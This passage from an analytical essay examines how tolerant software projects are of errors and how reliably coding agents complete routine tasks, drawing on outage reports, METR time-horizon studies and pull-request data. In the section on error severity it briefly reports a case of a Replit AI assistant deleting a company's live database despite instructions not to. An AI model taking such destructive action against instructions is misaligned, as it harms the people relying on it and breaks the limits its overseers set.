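The number of people a software error affects depends on how many users the faulty change reaches before someone stops it, and on how many other systems rely on the same component. In October 2025, a timing error in an automatic process at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, erased the address that other systems used to reach its DynamoDB database service in one region. According to Hall, the disruption then spread through AWS.

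Finally, a failure may do lasting damage to data. A web page that fails to load will load once the server recovers, but a program that overwrites customers' addresses leaves them wrong until someone restores them. Backups help only if they are recent and the team knows when the damage began.

Typical projects differ on all five.

| Project | Severity | Detection | Reversal | People affected | Lasting damage to data |
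|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Wasted time | Immediate, if its builder is watching | Edit it and run it again | A few | None, if it uses test data |
| Internal tool | Delays, or a bad decision based on a wrong number | Quick for a crash, perhaps never for a wrong number | Usually the same day | A team or a company | Usually repairable from the original records |
| Online shop | Lost sales or wrong charges | Minutes for an outage, perhaps weeks for wrong tax | Minutes for code, longer for refunds | Thousands | Some orders may need correction |
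| Payments system | Missing money, double charges | Minutes for refused payments, longer for wrong amounts | Quick for code, difficult for completed transfers | Thousands to millions | Wrong balances can spread to other firms' records |
| Cloud platform | Many companies' services stop | Usually minutes | Minutes to hours for a recent change, longer for an old one | Up to millions | Permanent, if customers' files have no backup |

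The projects in the table don't fall into a simple order from tolerant to strict. An internal tool affects few people, but its wrong output can be harder to notice than a shop's because nobody outside the company will complain. A cloud platform has engineers on duty at all hours, but one mistake can reach millions of people before the engineers respond. A prototype is the most tolerant of the five until its builder connects it to real customer data.

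Availability targets reflect some of these differences. An illustrative set of targets on the engineering blog youngju.dev (2026) allows a payments service 21.6 minutes of failure a month and internal tools 7.2 hours. But a company that accepts 21.6 minutes of refused payments would not necessarily accept charging customers twice for the same length of time.

### When other people come to depend on it

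CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a new file of detection rules, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's analysis that August, the rules required 21 input values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike's automatic checker, which also had a defect, had approved the file.

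CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix computers that had already crashed. On many of them, someone had to restart the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike had sent the file to customers without a gradual rollout, which limits the damage from a bad release. It introduced gradual rollouts for such files afterwards.

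The company's terms told customers not to use the product where a failure could cause death or serious injury, so by the company's own description it was ordinary software. Hospitals had nevertheless installed it on computers they needed to treat patients. Whether software is safety-critical depends on what its failure can do, so a program can become safety-critical when a customer installs it, even if its code stays the same.

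In November 2026, a failure on Microsoft's own servers disrupted Microsoft 365, its set of online services including email, documents and Teams meetings. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, puts the number of people affected in the millions. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Those 23 hours and 50 minutes equal the downtime that a 99.9% uptime target allows in about 33 months, although some users kept partial access.

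*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November, which blamed the outage on a defect that had been in service since July. An update to the gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services, could cause *lock contention*. A lock lets one part of a program use a shared resource while other parts wait, and under heavy load so many parts were waiting that the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had load-tested the update mainly on weaker machines, and it passed.

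It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November, Teams traffic moved to the gateway that also handled email, while nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), in its final version of 20 November, attributes the lost capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. The final report also adds peak North American traffic as a third condition. It says the service could normally have handled all three at once, and only the defect made the combination dangerous. The update had run for three months without failure, but only under the conditions that occurred in that time.

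The age of the defect also made it hard to undo. Microsoft normally limits a bad change by releasing it in stages, switching it off or restoring the previous version. Those methods couldn't quickly remove an update from months earlier, so engineers had to write a new one that restored the old behaviour. In an earlier outage, in October 2025, Microsoft could return to a recent version. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how Microsoft blocked further changes to its Azure cloud platform and restored the last settings known to work. Microsoft still didn't declare the outage over until more than six hours after it began that step.

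In a post on X on 13 November, a week before the final incident report, Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*). At the time, Microsoft blamed an earlier upgrade to its network capacity, an explanation it soon revised. The post leaves open whether a model helped write the July update. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, treats the outage as a failure of code that people had written and reviewed in the old way. If that is right, the outage provides a rough baseline for human error, since the defect went through expert review, load tests and three months of use before causing it.

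Many offices can manage without ordinary software such as email for an hour. Losing it for a day is more serious for an organisation such as Britain's National Health Service, which Windows Central reports was unable to use email or Teams. The supplier may bear little of that cost. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, the contract for its rented servers, caps credits for a month's downtime at what the customer owes for the affected service that month. A shop that pays $500 for servers and loses $50,000 in sales would get at most $500 in credit. A failure rate that suits the supplier may therefore be far too high for some of its customers.

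### Tolerance belongs to a component and a kind of failure

Most software projects tolerate some error. Companies plan for failures, release code with known defects and carry on after outages. But knowing that a project tolerates errors is rarely precise enough to decide how carefully someone should check a change.

Bigtable, Google's large storage system, serves some programs that need an answer while a user waits and others that analyse data later. Google can run separate groups of machines for the two uses, and the less reliable group may cost only 10% to 50% as much as the other. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage Service Level Agreement (SLA)* also sets different uptime levels for different classes of storage within a single product, including 99.0% for archived files in Stockholm.

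The online shop could make similar distinctions. It might accept missing product pictures on one page in 1,000 and a checkout that refuses one order in 10,000, but almost no double charges and no case in which one customer sees another's address. A change to the code that displays pictures would then need less checking than a change to the payment code, even if a model wrote both and the same team keeps them in one repository.

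That works only if a failure stays inside its component. CrowdStrike's rules were data rather than program code, but a mistake in them crashed whole computers. Microsoft's gateway carried traffic for both email and Teams, so a shift in one service's traffic helped bring down the other. If the shop's picture page and checkout use the same database, a slow picture search can hold up payments. The team then has to check the picture page's database queries as carefully as the checkout requires, even though a missing picture matters little.

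## What it means for a code-writing model to be reliable

Suppose two coding agents each make 100 routine changes to the online shop, and 90 of each agent's changes do everything the request asked for. Agent A fails on all ten changes that involve tax and succeeds on everything else. Agent B also fails ten times, but on different tasks each time the team reruns it, and one of its failures deletes customers' orders. The team can let agent A work on everything except tax, but it would have to check every change from agent B, even though the two agents have the same success rate.

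That rate measures only *average success*, the share of attempts that meet the standard. The team also needs to know how often repeated attempts at the same task give the same result (*consistency*), how well anyone can tell which attempts will fail (*predictability*), and how severe the failures are. Premise 2 of the argument, that models err at a measurable rate on routine tasks, covers only average success.

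### Measuring the properties separately

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from average success in 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times.

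The researchers scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Consistency was low in every model, even with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed the results, by amounts that varied widely between models.

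To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. *Calibration* measures whether those ratings match the success rate, and *discrimination* measures whether successful attempts get higher ratings than failed ones. A team that hopes to check only the doubtful changes needs good discrimination, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always gives a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the team choose which changes to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

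Errors have also become less severe. On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations did little or moderate harm, according to the language model that graded them. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. They cite a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from Replit, a maker of programming tools, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

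Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. They tried only one agent setup on each of two benchmarks, neither of which tests everyday programming, so the gap may differ for coding agents. Still, their results show that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee equal improvement in the other properties.

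### Repeated attempts

Researchers often summarise repeated attempts with two measures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the share on which all *k* succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@k is useful when a team can run an agent several times and has a test that picks out a working result. Pass^k matters more when an agent repeats a job every week and nobody chooses between attempts.

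Attempts are rarely independent, though. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gives an example from GPT-5, a model released in August 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success is 50%, the same as if every attempt at every task were a coin toss. But the chance of three successes in a row is

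1/3 + (1/3 × 1/8) = 37.5%.

| Measure | Every attempt a coin toss | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| All three attempts succeed (pass^3) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| At least one of three succeeds (pass@3) | 87.5% | 62.5% |

GPT-5's pattern makes a success easier to repeat but retrying less useful. If each attempt were a coin toss, ten attempts would produce at least one success on 99.9% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, no number of attempts can produce a success on more than two thirds of tasks. After one failure, the next attempt has a one in six chance of succeeding, and after two failures the chance is one in ten. By then the team would usually do better to add information to the request, try another model or give the task to a person. Even a successful retry helps only if someone or something can recognise it as correct.

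Some teams might run an agent several times and treat disagreement between the results as a warning. This can catch tasks among the third with mixed results, but if the agent always gets a task wrong, all three attempts may contain the same mistake.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found similar behaviour across METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

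This is hard to reconcile with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that METR's tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours of human work, so many are trivial or hopeless for any one model, which gets the same result on them every time. If so, consistency should be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. On GAIA, however, it rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. The two studies may have used very different kinds of task, and a team would have to make its own measurements of consistency.

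### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the model can work, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Each task is one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

To compute it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and in most cases a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The formula that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to

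success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81, which makes the curve shallow. A task half as long as the 50% horizon has a predicted success rate of 64%, and one a quarter as long has 76%. The task has to be less than a fifth as long to reach 80%.

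The curve is shallow partly because task length only roughly predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so a team can't reliably use time estimates to predict which small tasks an agent will fail.

Models also sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve further. METR recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve now dropped more steeply, even though the altered results were strictly better.

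Any single estimate of a time horizon needs a wide margin of error. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, with a 95% range of 117 to 480 minutes. The larger set included 31 tasks that METR estimated would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that systematic errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but would hardly change how fast horizons are growing. On the enlarged set, METR found that 50% horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

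The tasks are also more self-contained than most paid work and have clearer criteria for success. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire who doesn't know the codebase could do in two hours. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

A team that wanted to skip checking the model's work would care more about a 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring this horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three also gives 300 for a failure rate of 1%. METR's original set had only about 170 tasks across all lengths, and the enlarged one has 228.

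Faulty tasks would also spoil the measurement. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Extending GPT-5's original curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. According to the same note, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, if mistakes are costly and hard to spot. A team can't determine from published time horizons whether a model meets that standard.

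### How errors compound, and how agents repair them

An agent might take 50 steps to fix the shop's tax calculation, including searches, edits and test runs. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

With 200 steps it would be only 13%. On this reasoning, long tasks would need an almost perfect success rate at every step.

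Agents do better than this because many mistakes aren't final. If an agent opens the wrong file, it can open another. If its code crashes, it can read the error message and change the code. If it detects and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake behind, and the chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Small improvements in detecting mistakes can therefore matter as much as making fewer of them.

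The simple calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that misreads the tax rule at step 2 may carry out the other 49 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong result. No error message appears, so nothing prompts a repair.

Time horizons provide a rough test of how many failures compounding explains. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of human work, a model's 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but METR's fitted curve gives little more than one. With its failures on tasks under 15 minutes removed, the prediction is 2.9 hours and the curve gives just over two, which is much closer. Opus 4.6 apparently fails on easy tasks more often than compounding can explain. Splitting a large job into small ones may therefore help, but it won't eliminate errors.

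### Loud and silent failures

A *loud failure* stops the program, produces an error message or makes a test fail. Language models sometimes call functions that don't exist, and many programmers have lost confidence in them as a result. Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that these invented calls are the least harmful hallucinations because they normally cause an error as soon as the code runs. The programmer or a coding agent can then correct the call. Willison considers the real risk to be mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch. Code from language models usually has sensible names and convincing comments, which can make readers less suspicious of it.

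If an agent fixing the shop's tax calculation calls a rounding function that doesn't exist, the first sale in a test stops with an error. The original rounding defect raises no error, but a test that includes a $3.20 item would catch it. The share of failures that go undetected therefore depends on a project's checks as well as the model, and ordinary tests catch some kinds of mistake much better than others.

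In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) counted both kinds of failure in small programs for construction safety. Three older models each received 150 requests, written in the style of safety managers, foremen and site workers, and wrote one program per request. Uddin ran all 450 programs and had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether they followed US workplace safety rules.

| Model | Failed to run | Ran, but was wrong | Ran and was correct |
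|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 8 | 80 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 48 | 36 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 10 | 58 | 82 |
| All three | 66 | 174 | 210 |

Of the 384 programs that ran, 45% were silently wrong, and these silent failures made up almost three quarters of all failures. GPT-4o mini had the fewest crashes and the most silent failures, so someone who judged the models by whether their programs ran would have ranked it first.

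A foreman asked for a tool to check whether scaffold planks would hold two people. The program rated the planks safe because their strength, 500 pounds, exceeded the men's combined weight, 360 pounds. US rules require a scaffold to hold four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds in this case.

Another program correctly rejected a weak guardrail, but for the wrong reason. It compared the rail's strength with the weight of a hypothetical 70-kilogram worker and never checked the legal minimum. With a worker of 51 kilograms or less, it would have approved the same rail. A single test with a 70-kilogram worker would have missed the defect, as with the infusion pump's rounding line.

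The 45% figure is weak evidence of how often a current coding agent fails on routine work. Many of the requests left out necessary information, and Uddin instructed the models to make up realistic values for anything missing. The models also had only one attempt each and couldn't run their code and repair it. Two software developers who graded 90 of the programs mostly agreed with the AI judge, but neither was a safety specialist.

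A modern agent would probably have repaired most of the 66 programs that failed to run, because each one produced an error or timed out. The other 174 faulty programs ran without doing either. An agent that repairs only programs that fail to run can raise its success rate considerably, but nearly all its remaining mistakes will be in programs that run without an error or timeout.

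## How often coding agents complete routine engineering tasks

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks people give it, so we have to define routine work before we can use that rate to assess premise 2.

### What makes a task routine

A task is routine if it meets four conditions. The request and the project's files determine what a correct result is (specification). Programmers often make the kind of change it requires (familiarity). A skilled person who knows the code could finish it within a few hours (size). The agent can read all the information it needs (context).

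A coding task's size is easy to judge, but it can be a misleading sign of how routine the task is. Suppose someone asks an agent to make an online shop round sales tax to the nearest cent. The fix is one line of a kind programmers write every day. But the shop's accountant has agreed with the tax office to round once per order instead of once per item, and nobody wrote that down. An agent that rounds each item's tax passes a test on a single $3.20 item, where it correctly gets 16 cents. On ten items at 32 cents each, it rounds 1.6 cents up to 2 cents ten times, so the customer pays 20 cents in tax instead of 16.

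That one-line fix isn't routine, because neither the request nor the files contain the rounding rule. A newly hired programmer could easily make the same mistake. Adding a sentence about rounding to the repository's instructions for agents would make the fix routine. Teams can therefore make more of their work routine by writing down what their experienced members know.

### Tasks with checkable answers

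METR's self-contained time-horizon tasks mostly meet the conditions on specification and context, but many are far longer than routine work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and estimated a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from the same year.

In early March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR doesn't take that number literally, because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks and the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

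METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that on those with checkable answers, public models now have a 50% success rate on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. This time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same work. The 27-hour figure is uncertain because, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out, most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

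Models do less well where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI tests for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

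Few routine programming tasks need that much judgment. But programmers also use judgment when they notice that a request is ambiguous and ask about it. A test with a complete specification gives a model no reason to ask.

METR's formula can give a rough estimate of how often a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete a one-hour bug fix. The horizon alone is little help for a task that short, so the estimate also assumes that the curve of success rate against task length is about as steep for current models as it was for earlier ones. The table below uses the 27-hour horizon and the steepness of the curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

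| Human time for the task | Predicted failures, GPT-5's curve | Predicted failures, Opus 4.6's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 18% | 25% |

On the same assumptions, the 80% horizon would be about two and a half to five hours. These figures are extrapolations, and those for short tasks are the least certain because they are furthest from the 50% point. They still suggest that the best public models fail on roughly one in ten well-specified, self-contained, hour-long tasks.

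### Tasks that people delegate at work

OpenAI also measures how well its agents do on tasks from its own research staff. Nobody designed these tasks as a test, so some are vague and many depend on the company's internal systems.

The latest results come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 18 November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of the time on complex inference code, which runs a finished model when people use it.

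The gap between checking training runs and writing complex inference code fits the definition of a routine task fairly well. Checking a training run means looking for familiar signs of trouble in records that the agent can also read. Complex inference code has to be correct and very fast on particular hardware, and a change that helps one part can slow down another.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026). An AI agent classified the outcomes of researchers' requests, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to complete them. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks cover more than experiments. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026.

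OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which could change the success rate considerably. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, the outcome of 20 is unclear, and 46% of the other 80 succeed, there are about 37 known successes, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier can also be wrong about the cases it does decide, especially silent failures.

Human help matters more as tasks get longer. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have succeeded on fewer than 35% without help.

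*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. It finds no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end.

### Whether benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks these company figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal also reports 9 minutes for Google, but gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes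 for OpenAI.

Naam thinks the benchmark and workplace estimates differ because benchmark designers need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's workplace figure.

Naam derives these estimates by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, so they aren't METR's own measurements. The research group Epoch AI computes the index from models' scores on many benchmarks. The resulting 26.7 hours at 80% success is about the same as the horizon METR has since measured at 50% success, on harder tasks. If the 80% horizon is really between two and a half and five hours, it is about 12 to 25 times as long as OpenAI's workplace horizon, rather than 133 times.

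Ratios between horizons also exaggerate the difference in reliability, because METR's curves are so shallow that a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. For a three-hour task, the curves behind the table above predict that 14% to 22% of attempts fail. At OpenAI, 54% of attempts at tasks of two to four hours fell short of unassisted success, roughly three times the predicted rate. Comparing failure rates is more useful than comparing horizons for a team deciding how much to check.

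Part of the remaining gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents, because people delegate harder work as models improve. OpenAI reported this trend in its September post. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and its users give it 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. It completes 80 tasks. A better model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so users give it 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. It completes only 68, although it is better at both kinds. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because a two-hour task can be easy or hard.

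Some delegated tasks are also impossible, perhaps because the data no longer exists or the idea can't work. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 15% of tasks can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, this makes the 80% horizon about five and a half times shorter. If 18% can't be done, it becomes 17 times shorter, and above 20% no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI or Google, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap this explains.

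Counting only unassisted successes is a strict standard. An agent that stops to ask whether a shop rounds tax per item or per order has needed help, but it has also avoided a silent failure. Most teams would prefer this agent to one that guesses. Answering its questions takes staff time, which these teams would count separately from its error rate.

These replies weaken Naam's claim about how far agents' performance on real work lags behind their benchmark results, but the benchmarks are still not a good guide to error rates at work. A manager can't tell in advance which requests are impossible or badly specified, and an agent that attempts one may return something that looks finished.

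### Other tests of current models

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI does research and data analysis, so the result applies only loosely to programming, but it is another case where models with high benchmark scores fell short on real workplace tasks.

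In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, released GDPx, a deliberately difficult benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest overall score, 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but it calls GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. Safety filters lowered both models' overall scores by blocking some of the tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

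Kan and colleagues also describe Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models. In the same month, leading models failed more than four fifths of GDPx, which covers valuable and hard work, little of which would count as routine. Neither result gives a failure rate for a typical bug fix.

*From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) compares artificial and real programming tasks more directly. Models had to write a *class*, a block of code that groups related data with the functions that use it. A shopping cart class, for example, might hold a list of items and functions to add an item or calculate the total. On ClassEval, a set of 100 classes that researchers wrote for testing, seven models got 84% to 89% right. On 400 Python classes from real open-source projects, they got 24% to 35% right.

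In a related test of three 2025 models on 300 real classes, o4-mini passed 29%, Qwen 3 Coder 35% and Claude 4 Sonnet 36%. Models had improved a lot on the artificial classes in ClassEval since GPT-4, a 2023 model, passed only 37% of them, but they still failed most of the real ones.

Rahman checked whether the models had memorised some answers. They did no better on projects that were public before their training ended than on later ones, so memorisation doesn't explain the results. Adding documentation to the request made almost no difference. Giving models related code from elsewhere improved results by 4% to 7%, but only when the specification was incomplete.

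A class from a real project often relies on code in other files. For example, if a shopping cart class needs a customer's delivery region, a model without access to the customer class may write "region" when the field is called "delivery_zone", which stops the program with an error. Two types of error roughly like this one, together with failed test checks, made up 84% of all failures.

A model could also fail the tests for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its code. A program called Pynguin generated the tests from the existing code, so a model's class could fail because it differed from the original in a detail that was not in the request. Measured against the four conditions, many of these tasks were familiar and small but lacked specification or context.

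A coding agent that searches the repository and runs the tests would find many of the missing names and fix the resulting errors, so 24% to 35% is probably far too low for a current agent. The range is better evidence that models depend heavily on seeing the rest of the code, and that a high score on self-contained exercises shows little about how they handle code that relies on other parts of a project.

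### Which pull requests projects accept

Pull requests provide evidence from ordinary programming, where project maintainers decide whether to merge the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents of 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). Maintainers merged 71% of them.

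The table gives the share of pull requests merged for five kinds of task. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, and GitHub's Copilot had the lowest overall merge rate. The totals for tests and new features are calculated from each agent's rates and counts.

| Task | All five agents | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 92% | 61% |
| Tests | 79% | 84% | 37% |
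| New features | 71% | 81% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 82% | 42% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 27% |

Codex and Copilot each did slightly better on bug fixes than on new features, although the combined totals show the reverse. This is largely because Codex wrote 69% of the new features but only 54% of the bug fixes. Performance work, which aims to make a program faster, had low merge rates for both agents and seems to have been harder.

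The gap between agents may reflect more than the quality of their code. If a developer checks an agent's work before opening a pull request, the bad attempts don't count. An agent that opens a pull request as soon as it starts work has all its failures counted. The agents may also have worked on projects with different review practices.

A merge rate isn't an error rate, mainly because projects reject pull requests for many reasons besides mistakes. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 that projects had turned down:

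| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| No person meaningfully reviewed it | 228 | 38% |
| Another pull request already did the same work | 142 | 24% |
| The project's automatic checks failed | 99 | 17% |
| The project didn't want the feature | 24 | 4% |
| The code was incorrect | 19 | 3% |
| The code was incomplete | 15 | 3% |
| Other reasons | 35 | 6% |
| No longer available to read | 38 | 6% |

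Only 133 of the 600 unmerged pull requests in the sample, or 22%, failed because a reviewer or an automatic check found a fault in the code. If the same share applied to all unmerged pull requests, about 6% of all the pull requests the agents submitted would have been rejected for a known fault. This estimate is rough because the sample overrepresented the less common agents.

The true share of defective pull requests was almost certainly higher than 6%. Some of the 228 that nobody properly reviewed surely contained defects. Reviewers may also have sent faulty code back for correction and merged it later, and a merged pull request can contain a defect that everyone missed.

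The study supports keeping changes small, as the size condition would suggest. Rejected pull requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones, although the effect of size was fairly weak. Each additional failed automatic check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

### What error rate a team can assume

Researchers can measure how often models err, so premise 2 holds in that limited sense, but the rate varies too much to give one figure for "routine work". The best public models probably fail between 6% and 13% of the time on well-specified, self-contained benchmark tasks that would take a person an hour. Models fail about 20% of the time on tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate and that would take a person about 12 minutes, by Naam's calculation. On delegated tasks of two to four hours, they fail more than half the time if nobody helps. Routine work in a typical company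 probably lies between the benchmark tasks and the research tasks, because it depends more on private code and unwritten rules than the benchmark does but is more familiar than AI research.

These figures measure how often agents complete tasks, whereas *e* in the formula *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) is the share of submitted changes that contain a defect. *e* can be much lower than the failure rate, because an agent may fail by giving up, running out of time or producing code so plainly broken that the user discards it, and none of those attempts becomes a pull request. It can also be higher, if the program or person that graded the attempts missed some of the silent failures.

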